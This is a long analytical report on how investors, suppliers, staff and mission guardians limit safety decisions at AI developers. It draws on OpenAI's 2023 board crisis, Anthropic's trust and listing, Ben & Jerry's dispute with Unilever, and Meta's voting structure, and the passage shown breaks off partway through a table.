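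Once most of the staff had signed the letter, even an employee who trusted the board had reason to sign too. If 700 of 770 people left, anyone who stayed would own shares in a company with hardly any researchers. Each signature made the threat more credible, and the directors had no comparable way to gather support.

The directors also explained their decision badly. Altman testified that the board gave him little justification beyond alleging that he lacked candour (Quartz, 2026). Murati thought he had at times been deceptive, but she pressed the directors for a fuller explanation and feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. The board thus lost the support of two of its most important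 insiders, even though both shared its complaints.

Microsoft's job offers strengthened the employees' position whether or not the company also made demands. Its intentions are disputed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding Altman's return and testified that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary. Musk's lawyer called Nadella instrumental in bringing Altman back and in choosing the new board (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

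The board might have prevailed with a narrower decision, such as delaying one model by a month. Dismissing Altman put the full value of everyone's shares at risk. A delay would have cost shareholders far less and given staff little reason to resign together. The crisis is therefore stronger evidence against relying on dismissal than against a veto over releases. This is a problem for Anthropic's trust, which can replace directors but has no direct power over a launch.

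### Money that arrives in stages

Investors can apply pressure more quietly by paying in instalments. Venture capital funds, which invest in young companies, usually spread their money over several rounds. As a company spends its cash, it becomes more dependent on the next payment. It can look for other investors, but Weiss explained that new investors may take an existing investor's refusal to put in more money as a sign that something is wrong.

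An investor can also attach conditions to money it has already agreed to provide. OpenAI accepted such conditions in two large rounds:

- In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion. According to a Reuters report that Weiss quoted, the deal depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap on investors' profits within two years.
- In March 2025 it announced a round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

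OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline. Investors received ordinary shares in the new company, and the nonprofit kept control through its right to appoint the directors. The investors had no votes in the nonprofit, but they had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a change that only the nonprofit could approve.

The investors did not get everything OpenAI had first proposed. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the nonprofit keep a role, including its safety veto. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they did not need the investors' money. The investors' conditions concerned corporate structure and profits, not a particular model, so they don't show that investors tried to force an unsafe release.

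Weiss used a simple model to show why even a well-meaning safety body might give in to a financial threat. In the model, a young company has one product, and its safety body wants to do what is best for society. A new safety feature would make the product 10 points more valuable to society but less profitable. The company's only investor threatens to withdraw its funding unless the company releases the product immediately. If the company closes, the product's value to society is zero.

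| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Decision without the threat | Decision under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | No release, and the company closes | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the safety body gives in because a useful product with a known weakness is better than no product. The veto is still legally valid, and nobody has acted corruptly. A safety body that always refused would never give in to this pressure, but it would also block products that do more good than harm.

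The result depends on the investor being willing to carry out the threat. The investor loses its stake if the company closes, so a safety body with some cash in reserve might sensibly refuse to give in. The threat also fails if another investor is willing to provide the money. Weiss's model therefore fits a startup desperate for funding much better than a developer whose shares are in high demand.

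### Investors' consent rights

Many investors also negotiate the contractual right to approve major decisions, such as issuing new shares or selling the company. This right rarely lets an investor order a release, but it can limit a safety body's alternatives.

For example, an investor might threaten to withhold $200 million unless a developer launches a model. The safety body then finds a foundation that will provide the same amount and accept a six-month delay. If the first investor can veto new share issues, it can block the foundation's investment and leave the company with only one source of money, even if the terms of the veto don't mention safety. The investor might also block a charter amendment that would strengthen the safety body.

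Investors have ordinary reasons to want these rights, since a founder might sell shares too cheaply to a friend or accept a bad offer because the company is short of cash. But Weiss pointed out that an investor can misuse such a right by blocking a good financing offer in order to lead the round itself.

Founders of the most sought-after AI companies have been able to limit investors' vetoes, according to Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a law firm's account of recent financings. Some investors, for example, can block a sale only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their money. In some deals, common stockholders, typically founders and employees, have gained vetoes of their own. A safety body could try to obtain similar terms, but it would need to do so while investors are still competing to invest.

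### Suppliers of computing power

AI developers also depend on the companies that supply their chips and data centres. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. By 2024 Microsoft had reportedly committed more than $13 billion to OpenAI. A substantial part of that is thought to have been credits for Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI couldn't use to buy computing power elsewhere.

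Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic without general votes. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought $26 billion of similar non-voting shares alongside Anthropic's public offering in November 2026, according to Zinner. Five of these seven companies already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

Some of these companies have contracts that give them rights their shares don't. The contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it fails to pay rent. AMD, for instance, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as its chips were delivered and deployed in line with certain milestones. If Anthropic's board slowed the company's expansion for safety reasons, some of that money might arrive later.

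As Zinner pointed out, the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A cloud company would also have good reasons to hesitate, since by cutting off Anthropic it would lose a major customer and reduce the value of its own shares in Anthropic. Anthropic has several suppliers, so it may be able to replace part of what one withholds, though moving a large training run to different chips can take time.

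The listing reduced some suppliers' leverage because Anthropic received money without having to meet the conditions they had attached to it. Google had offered Anthropic another $20 billion in conditional financing, then bought about $10 billion of stock, which cut the remaining offer to $10 billion. AMD's purchase similarly used up $2.5 billion of its commitment.

Anthropic's own spending commitments may put more pressure on it than any supplier does. It had promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, enough to cover that first year but only about 13% of the total.

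These bills remain due even if the trust's directors delay a model. A delay of a few weeks would probably matter little to a company with so much cash, but a delay of a year could cut the revenue Anthropic needs for later payments. Management could then truthfully tell the board that the company might run short of money, even if nobody outside the company had threatened anything.

### Staff who own shares

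Employees can leave together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do, and a replacement workforce would need months or years to rebuild their knowledge. Employees who own stock also have the same interest as investors in a successful launch. An engineer with $3 million of stock would lose $300,000, perhaps more than a year's salary, if a delayed release cut the share price by 10%.

But it is hard to know how far money explains what OpenAI's employees did in November 2023. Many liked Altman or feared that their work would fall apart, and the board did little to change their minds. Sutskever, for example, had a strong financial reason to avoid a crisis (in 2026 he estimated his OpenAI stake at about $7 billion), yet he helped start the effort to remove Altman and then reversed himself.

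Staff can also use their leverage in favour of safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they worried about its direction. Jan Leike, who led safety research there, resigned in 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as TIME reported. Rosie Campbell testified that she left later that year after learning OpenAI would dissolve her team, which worked on preparing for powerful AI.

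These departures embarrassed OpenAI, but they gave its leaders much less reason to change course than 700 simultaneous resignations would have. Safety researchers are usually a small part of the workforce, and each resignation leaves fewer allies for the next dispute. A safety body that wants employees on its side probably has to earn their trust before it makes an expensive decision, because they will be harder to persuade once they hear that their shares may be worthless.

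### Microsoft's part in OpenAI's safety reviews

An investor can also take part in the safety decision. OpenAI and Microsoft used to have a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed powerful models before release. Microsoft had a financial interest in launching these models, but it also had a reputation to protect and its own experience of running large public services. If each company's representatives could block a release, Microsoft's could stop one that OpenAI's had approved.

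Little is known about how the board worked. Neither company appears to have published the board's voting rules, a list of its decisions, or what would happen if the two sides disagreed. Most of the public evidence concerns models that bypassed the board.

Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India before the joint board had approved it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a report on the trial, described this test as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. According to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, McCauley also testified that Altman once told OpenAI's directors that three variants of a model had gone through the safety board when only one had.

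Murati described a third case, testifying that Altman had falsely said OpenAI's legal department had exempted a new model from the board's review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert, was asked about a similar allegation involving GPT-4 Turbo. He said a nonprofit's directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming the allegation was true, since his job was to explain a board's duties, not to establish the facts.

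None of this evidence shows that Microsoft used its seats to push an unsafe model through a vote. The joint board's more obvious weakness was that someone could release a model, or tell others that it needed no review, before the board decided. Giving Microsoft fewer seats would not have fixed that. A technical control that kept a model off public servers until the board recorded its approval might have worked better.

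### Does dependence make a safety veto hopeless?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have protected themselves from the wrong people. It builds on a theory by economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why companies abandon social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers $50 for shares worth $40 and plans to raise profits by cutting safety tests. A small shareholder may dislike the plan but sell anyway, because one person's refusal won't stop the takeover. Directors who expect this may cut the tests themselves so that nobody can profit from a takeover.

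The chapter adapts this theory to AI developers that have already limited shareholders' power:

1. The developer protects its board from shareholders so that the directors can put safety ahead of profit.
2. It still needs skilled staff and computing power, which are scarce and expensive.
3. A young company has little cash and cannot borrow much, so it pays employees and suppliers partly in shares.
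4. Those shares give them a reason to favour risky but profitable decisions.
5. Unlike most shareholders, they can also cripple the company by leaving or cutting off its supplies.
6. Protecting the board from shareholders therefore leaves it exposed to people who want similar things and have more power to get them.

The events of November 2023 make the fifth step persuasive. The fourth is less certain, because employees may care about their colleagues, their reputations or the company's mission as well as their shares. The chapter describes its account of the crisis as speculation. The third step has also weakened for the largest developers. A company that has just raised more than $100 billion could pay many of its suppliers in cash, although its employees would still hold their existing shares.

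The chapter considers two main remedies. A developer could give employees more shares if it meets safety targets and fewer if accidents occur, perhaps with a body like Anthropic's trust judging the results. But safety is hard to measure, and some harms might appear only years after employees receive their shares. The developer could also raise money through bonds that it need not repay if it keeps its social commitments, and pay staff in cash from the proceeds. But few investors would buy such bonds on the scale that AI development requires.

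Weiss reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He observes that board seats and vetoes are only part of what gives people control over a company, since anyone who provides money, computing power or unusual expertise can threaten to withdraw it. A safety body that cares about AI's benefits as well as its dangers will normally prefer an imperfect compromise to the company's collapse, so it will make concessions to the people the company most needs, even if they have no vote.

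Weiss adds that independence from investors doesn't make someone a good judge of AI systems. Outsiders may have fewer conflicts of interest than the founders but know less about the technology, and they may miss a danger or block a safe product. The special structure may also make it harder to raise money and hire people. In a shorter version of his argument, Weiss suggested that such arrangements might be better understood as a way to advertise a commitment to safety than as a way to enforce it.

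The two arguments suggest different remedies. If shares are the main problem, paying staff and suppliers in cash should make them less eager for risky releases. On Weiss's account, that would not be enough, because a cloud company that owned no shares could still want an early release to sell more computing power, and could still threaten to cut off the developer. A second supplier or a large cash reserve would then protect a safety veto more than paying in cash instead of shares.

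One reply to both arguments is that investors and suppliers also depend on developers, because only a few companies can build leading models. If ten investors want to buy shares and one objects to a safety rule, the developer can sell to the other nine. Anthropic's suppliers accepted billions of dollars' worth of shares without general votes, and Goodwin describes founders rejecting investors' usual terms. Weiss himself accepts that a small group of elite startups may have enough bargaining power to bear the costs of an unusual structure.

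This reply is strongest when the founders, the staff and the safety body agree. If researchers who are hard to replace support a delay, they can make an impatient investor wait, because the investor has nowhere better to put its money. But the bargaining power belongs to the people investors want to work with, and a committee or trust cannot use that power against those people. In November 2023, OpenAI had one of the most sought-after workforces in the world and investors eager to buy its shares. Those investors wanted a company with Altman and his researchers, so their demand weakened the board's position.

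## Do mission guardians whom investors cannot dismiss protect the mission?

The record so far is short and mixed. At the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, directors whom the owner could not dismiss kept their disputes private for about two decades, then started a public fight in 2021 and lost it. OpenAI's nonprofit directors lost their fight within five days. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) concludes from these two cases that such guardians can be worse than useless. The cases better support the narrower conclusion that guardians are likely to fail if they can provoke a powerful opponent but cannot control how it responds.

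### Why guardians might do too much

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, use the term "mission guardian" for a self-appointed person whom a company empowers to override its investors for the sake of a social mission. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The company raises money from people who want a profit, then lets guardians decide how much of that profit to give up.
2. Nobody has an agreed way to measure a benefit to humanity, so the company cannot pay guardians according to how well they achieve it.
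3. Guardians choose their own successors and investors cannot replace them. Their legal duties are too loose to make much difference.
4. Guardians may therefore do too little, giving way to investors, founders and staff who want growth.
5. They may also do too much, because nobody can stop them from taking a stand that costs investors dearly.
6. An expensive stand can backfire and leave the mission worse off too, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

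The fourth step is the usual criticism of safety bodies, and the pressure on OpenAI's board shows why people make it. The last two steps are Fried and Reiter's own. The fifth is hard to dispute, since anyone who answers to nobody can make a serious mistake. The sixth needs more support, because guardians usually care about the mission more than anyone else does, even without a bonus, and it is not obvious why their mistakes would hurt it. Fried and Reiter rely on Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI to show that this happens, so their argument depends on the details of those cases.

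They also argue that the risk grows with time, because a company that appoints sensible guardians today cannot choose who will hold their seats in twenty years. Ben & Jerry's first independent directors came from its old board, and nobody in 2000 expected their successors to fight the owner over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

### What Ben & Jerry's and Unilever agreed in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in the late 1970s and ran it with openly progressive aims. By 1999 its stock had lost nearly half its peak value. Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and accepted an unusual division of power to close the deal.

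Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finance, operations and anything else the agreement did not give to the board. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. Independent directors held the other nine and chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and decided how to spend its charitable budget. It could also block any licence of the trademark that a majority reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity.

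This gave the independent directors secure seats and a real veto, but almost no way to act on their own. Every employee ultimately reported to a chief executive Unilever had picked.

The guardians still seem to have changed an important business decision once. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan in 2008 to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the directors objected that the closure would betray the social mission. The board gave this account in its later lawsuit against Unilever, so it isn't neutral, but it is the best evidence of such influence.

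### The fight over the Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, including in territories beyond its 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to stop sales in those territories. Anuradha Mittal, who became the board's chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the issue. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

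The directors did not control even the wording of the announcement. Their draft did not mention further sales in Israel, but the chief executive had a sentence added saying that the company would stay there "through a different arrangement". The board then told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position. The added sentence mattered because, as Fried and Reiter explain, Israeli law prevents a seller from refusing customers because of where they are, so Ben & Jerry's would have had to leave Israel in order to leave the territories.

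Fried and Reiter think the board exceeded its powers. The governing documents listed eleven social priorities, mostly about sustainability, philanthropy and ingredients, and any change had to be consistent with the company's historical mission. The articles of incorporation also called that mission "nonpartisan". But the same articles referred to eliminating injustices in "international communities", and the directors relied on the say over trademark licences that the agreement gave them. The parties settled before any court decided who was right.

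Unilever bypassed the board in June 2022 by settling a lawsuit that Zinger had brought. It transferred the local business to him, with the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand but not the English one. He could then sell the ice cream indefinitely without having to renew a licence.

The board sued the following month, and the two sides settled in December. Unilever promised two donations of $2.5 million each to human rights organisations that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also promised to buy from a Palestinian almond collective, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year on these purchases for at least ten years.

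The settlement soon led to new disputes. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choices, two organisations that supported a boycott of Israel, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. That November the board sued again, claiming that Unilever had wrongly blocked donations, failed to pay the almond farmers and stopped the company from posting about Israel. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 it also stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year. Unilever said the trustees had resisted an audit.

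### How the owner emptied the board

In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into a new listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever did so at least partly to escape the independent directors. Unilever described the move as an attempt to win back shareholders' confidence.

Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, a step Unilever had not taken in 25 years. The limit counted time already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026, only the owner's two appointees were left. Magnum said it would name a new independent chair, who would then choose new independent directors.

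The former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the bylaw changes, and their case was still open when Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026. If Magnum wins, that would mean the owner could rewrite the rules that protected the directors' seats, making them a poor example of guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. Fried and Reiter reply that everyone, including Unilever, acted for more than four years as if the directors could not be removed.

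*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) gives a more favourable assessment of the independent board, finding its make-up "surprisingly resilient in preserving social mission" and far more effective than contractual promises. Within a year of the paper's publication, the board had no independent directors. The comparison with contracts may still be right, since the directors kept their seats for three years after Unilever sold the Israeli business over their objections. But van den Hoek's other lesson has held up better, that founders who care about a mission should keep the votes, because whoever can vote and sell the shares ends up shaping the company.

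### How much did the fight cost Unilever?

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value during the battle, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Unilever did lose that much, but nobody has shown how much of the loss the dispute with Ben & Jerry's caused.

| Cost to Unilever or its investors | Size | Connection to the board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Promises in the settlement | $5 million in donations and at least $20 million for almond farmers over ten years | Direct |
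| State pension funds selling Unilever securities | Almost $1 billion | Direct, but a sale is not a loss of the same size |
| Fall in market value in July 2021 | Almost $10 billion | Disputed, because Unilever reported disappointing results at about the same time |
| Fall in market value over the following months | $20 billion to $26 billion | Disputed, because Unilever had other problems |
| The chief executive's departure, announced in September 2022 | Hard to price | Disputed |

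Gioino reported the figures for the pension funds and for the longer fall in market value. When a pension fund sells its shares, another investor buys them, so Unilever loses money only to the extent that the sale lowers its share price or makes it harder for the company to raise capital. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, a tiny part of a company worth about $150 billion.

The boycott is one plausible cause of the July fall, but Unilever had also just warned that rising commodity prices would reduce its profit margins. To isolate the boycott's effect, a researcher would have to compare Unilever's share price with those of similar companies hour by hour around each announcement. Fried and Reiter did not attempt this.

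The later losses are even harder to attribute. In January 2022, news broke that Unilever had offered about £50 billion for the consumer health business of the drug maker GSK. Shareholders disliked the bid, and Unilever's stock fell sharply. When Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement that September, Reuters linked it to the bid and to the arrival of activist investor Nelson Peltz. Peltz had also urged Jope to end the boycott, so the dispute may have contributed.

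The GSK bid came from managers and directors whom investors could dismiss, and it still alarmed those investors. Accountability makes it easier to replace people after an expensive mistake, but it doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes.

### Did the guardians defeat their own mission?

Ben & Jerry's directors failed badly, and their successors lost the power to end Zinger's licence. Fried and Reiter go further and argue that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Zinger can now sell the ice cream indefinitely. That overstates the harm, because Zinger had been selling in Israel for more than thirty years and would probably have kept renewing his licence if the board had stayed silent. The directors also won promises of money for causes they supported.

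Why the directors failed matters more for AI companies. Unilever could not dismiss them at the time, but it could sell the business they wanted to restrict. If the 2000 agreement had clearly required the board's consent to such a sale, the directors might have won. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than succeeding. The first explanation calls for a wider or clearer veto, and only the second is a reason to make guardians easier to remove.

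OpenAI fits the argument less well. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 endangered investors' money, but the company survived, and the share sale it had been arranging still went ahead a few months later. Fried and Reiter count the episode as a failure of the mission because Altman returned and safety-minded researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati later left to found competing companies. These changes may well have made OpenAI less safe, but the directors' testimony in 2026 was mainly about Altman's honesty. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may not have been motivated by safety, and argue that the result was bad either way. Their argument is a fair warning to investors, but it is weaker evidence that people who try to protect safety end up harming it.

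Nobody can observe how either company would have behaved without guardians. Ben & Jerry's might have closed the Waterbury factory, and OpenAI might have released models earlier in the years before the crisis. Guardians' successes are often much harder to count than their public fights, because a manager who expects an objection may never make the proposal.

Fried disclosed that he had served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the paper's disputes, without saying which dispute or which side had hired him. Most of the paper's facts come from court filings and news reports that others can check. But his involvement is a reason to look harder at its contested judgments, such as the view that the board exceeded its mission, particularly as much of the account relies on Unilever's own filings.

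### Are there really only three such companies?

Fried and Reiter identify three companies that combine investors with guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They call Anthropic's trustees only partly insulated because stockholders can remove them. They therefore base their verdict on fully insulated guardians on two companies, so adding even one success would change the overall record.

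They leave out companies such as Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla, which are controlled by mission-driven bodies but have no outside investors to harm. Reuters Founders Share Company, which their paper does not discuss, is harder to leave out. It holds a single special share in Thomson Reuters, the news and information group, and its directors must protect the Trust Principles, which commit the group to independent and unbiased news. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, owns about 70% of the ordinary shares but cannot change the rights of the special share without Founders Share Company's consent. Founders Share Company can also use the special share to outvote an unapproved buyer who acquires a large stake.

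A nomination committee, not the shareholders, chooses Thomson Reuters' mission guardians, and the committee has included judges from the European Court of Human Rights. The arrangement dates from 1984, when Reuters first sold shares to the public. *The Economist* has a similar arrangement. Its trustees have no claim on the profits, but the choice of editor needs their approval.

These examples contradict the broad claim in Fried and Reiter's abstract that guardians who could override investors had existed only once before. Their narrower claim, about guardians whose missions were "sharply at odds" with investors' interests from the start, mostly holds. Banks and newspapers pay for Reuters' news because they trust it, so independence is usually good for business. Independence and profit could still conflict, for instance if a government threatened to ban the group's profitable data services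 over a critical article. But a guardian of unbiased news will seldom have to stop the company from selling its main product, as a guardian of AI safety may have to do.

The Reuters guardians are also only a modest success, because they have faced few hard tests. The biggest came when Thomson wanted to buy Reuters, whose rules limited any shareholder to 15%. The guardians waived the limit for Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, and the merger went ahead in 2008. The waiver may have been sensible, since the family promised to support the Trust Principles. A critic could equally say that the guardians gave up their main protection against a dominant owner the first time someone sought to become one.

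### What Novo Nordisk and Hershey add

Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, and The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, each have outside investors but are controlled by a foundation or trust. Fried and Reiter argue that neither example should reassure OpenAI's investors, because each controller needs its company to make money. The Hershey trust has about 80% of the votes and uses its income to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation aims to give the company a stable basis and to fund medical research and other causes. Neither controller has to choose between its purpose and a profitable product the way OpenAI's committee might.

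Such a controller can act quickly, as Novo Nordisk's foundation did in 2025. The company's shares had fallen by more than half from their 2024 peak as it lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. The foundation, which has about three-quarters of the votes, wanted to replace much of the board, while the chair, Helge Lund, preferred more gradual change. In October, Lund and the six other independent directors announced that they would leave. The next month, the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became the company's chair.

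This mostly supports Fried and Reiter's distinction, because the foundation used its power to improve the business. But it shows that a shared interest in profit doesn't prevent serious conflict. The departing directors owed their duties to the whole company, and they left because they disagreed with the foundation about how to run it. The other shareholders owned most of the equity but didn't have enough votes to settle the dispute.

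Hershey had a different kind of conflict in 2002, when the trustees and the investors wanted much the same thing and a public official stopped them. The trustees tried to sell the company so that the school would not depend on a single stock, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, worried about the local community, obtained a court order against the sale, and the trustees abandoned it. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that the failed sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.

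### Would a failsafe make guardians better?

Fried and Reiter's remedy is to let a large enough majority of stockholders remove the guardians, a power they call a kill switch and Anthropic calls a failsafe. They think its main value is deterrence. Fried told Gioino that guardians could then "push things in a certain direction, but they can't go too far". He added that the arrangement was untested, and that others might copy it if it worked for ten or fifteen years.

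A failsafe could also make investors more willing to fund a company with cautious trustees, because they would know they could remove a reckless one. Morley and colleagues wrote that the majority needed to use Anthropic's failsafe would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and commitment more important. That plan would give investors the most protection while the trust was new and make trustees harder to remove later.

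The main objection is that investors bear most of the cost of caution but only part of the harm from a disaster. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would remove guardians who were acting on a real danger to humanity, because investors would share the guardians' concern or fear public criticism and government intervention. This is plausible if the danger is obvious, but AI developers are more likely to face a small and uncertain risk.

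Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion and its guardians want to delay a model for a year, which would cost shareholders $50 billion. Releasing the model might cause an accident that wipes out the company and does $10 trillion of damage in total. For society, the delay is worth its cost if the chance of the accident is above 0.5%, because 0.5% of $10 trillion is $50 billion. For shareholders who own nothing else, the delay pays only if the chance is above about 3.3%. If the true risk is 2%, the guardians are right to delay the model, but even well-informed shareholders have a financial reason to remove them.

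Large investment funds that own shares in the whole economy would suffer more of the damage, which narrows the gap. The guardians may also overestimate the risk. If the true risk is 0.1%, the failsafe stops them from holding back a useful product. But nobody knows the true figure, so in practice a failsafe lets the people who pay for the delay decide whose estimate to believe.

Fried and Reiter accept that a failsafe makes guardians more likely to do too little. They also say they do not know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society. Their case for a failsafe is therefore much stronger as advice to investors than as a plan for public safety.

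A failsafe also probably would not have saved the mission at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, so any stockholder vote would have let it dismiss the independent directors at will, reducing the board to an advisory panel. At OpenAI, investors would probably have voted the directors out in November 2023. That would have been more orderly than a mass resignation threat, but Altman would still have returned. Fear of removal might have discouraged both boards from starting their fights, sparing investors the trouble but leaving the directors' complaints unresolved.

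A company could limit the damage by keeping the guardians' decisions in force for a time after their removal. For example, stockholders could vote to replace the trustees, but the trustees' refusal to release a model would stand for six months, and the new trustees would have to be independent of the investors who called the vote. Determined investors could wait that long, but by then they would have six months of test results, and some might change their minds.

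### What Anthropic's filing changes

Anthropic's listing made it easier for the founders to block use of the failsafe. Their share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors cannot form even a simple majority without them, let alone a supermajority. Fried and Reiter, who finished their paper in May 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus, described the failsafe as a power of investors. They expected a listing to dilute the founders' shares and make it harder for them to block its use.

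If the failsafe depends on the general vote, outside investors can no longer use it alone. And if Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can use it together, the threat meant to restrain the trustees comes from insiders. Trustees who kept the founders' support would have little to fear even if they cost investors money, but upsetting the founders over a popular product would put them at risk even if outside investors were content.

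The listing may have removed another protection for investors. Fried and Reiter found that some board decisions could require the approval of either the director elected by preferred investors or at least 61% of all directors. The trust's four directors are only 57% of a seven-member board, so they would have needed that director's consent or a fifth vote. The preferred investors have since lost their seat. If any version of the rule survived, the trust would need the vote of a director whom the founders helped elect.

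Anthropic's founders now look rather like what Fried and Reiter call mission guardians themselves. They decide how much profit to give up for a mission that nobody can measure, and investors cannot dismiss them. Unlike the trustees, they own stock worth billions of dollars, which gives them a reason to avoid the reckless gestures that worry Fried and Reiter. The stock also gives them a reason to resist a costly delay, and in that case the trustees would need protection from the founders. Fried and Reiter predicted that few companies would follow Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI in empowering people whom investors cannot dismiss, but Anthropic's new share structure already looks like a partial exception.

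## What limits safety decisions at developers controlled by a founder or parent company?

Very little inside the company limits these decisions. At Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, employees can review a model and recommend against releasing it, but they answer to managers whom a founder or parent company can replace. Outside investors have little power over the founder or parent company either, so it could use its votes to force through a dangerous release or to protect an expensive delay.

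### DeepMind's attempts to gain independence from Google

DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, negotiated safety terms before Google bought it in 2014. According to 9to5Google, citing the magazine *1843*, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

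On paper, this agreement gave DeepMind's board more power than OpenAI's committee, which can halt a release but does not control the model. But the account rests largely on one unnamed person, and DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board. Under the reported terms, the board would take charge only of AGI, so it would have no say over earlier models, and someone would have to decide when a model qualified. After the purchase, Google also owned DeepMind, the other party to the contract, and could have had it agree to change the terms unless an outsider could enforce them.

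DeepMind's founders kept seeking a more secure arrangement, including a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). In April 2021, co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff the negotiations were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Verge identified this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council and quoted DeepMind as saying it still had "operational autonomy".

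Google was willing to let DeepMind run its own research, but not to grant the legal separation that would have let DeepMind refuse Google's instructions. Google had a commercial reason, since it had bought the laboratory and, under such a separation, might have lost control of the laboratory's most valuable work.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The September 2025 version of the combined unit's Frontier Safety Framework sets rules for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help with cyberattacks. Developers must write a safety case arguing that the risk is acceptable, and they can't make the model generally available until an internal governance body finds the case adequate. An earlier version named several such bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg leads.

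These reviewers may understand the models better than any outside trustee would, but they work for Google and apply a policy that Google can rewrite. They answer to the management and board of Alphabet, Google's parent. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

Hassabis now proposes that a standards body within the US government oversee the leading AI developers, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from July 2026. Google could lobby such a body but could not dismiss its members.

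### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, can elect the company's directors without anyone else's support. He owns nearly all of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, giving him 61% of the votes but only about 13% of the economic interest, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on an investor network's website. Figures that Meta (2026) reported from its annual meeting in May imply a total of about 5.62 billion votes, of which Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion are 60.8%.

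Shareholders at that meeting voted on several proposals about AI and voting rights, and all of them failed.

| Proposal | Support among all votes cast | Estimated support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
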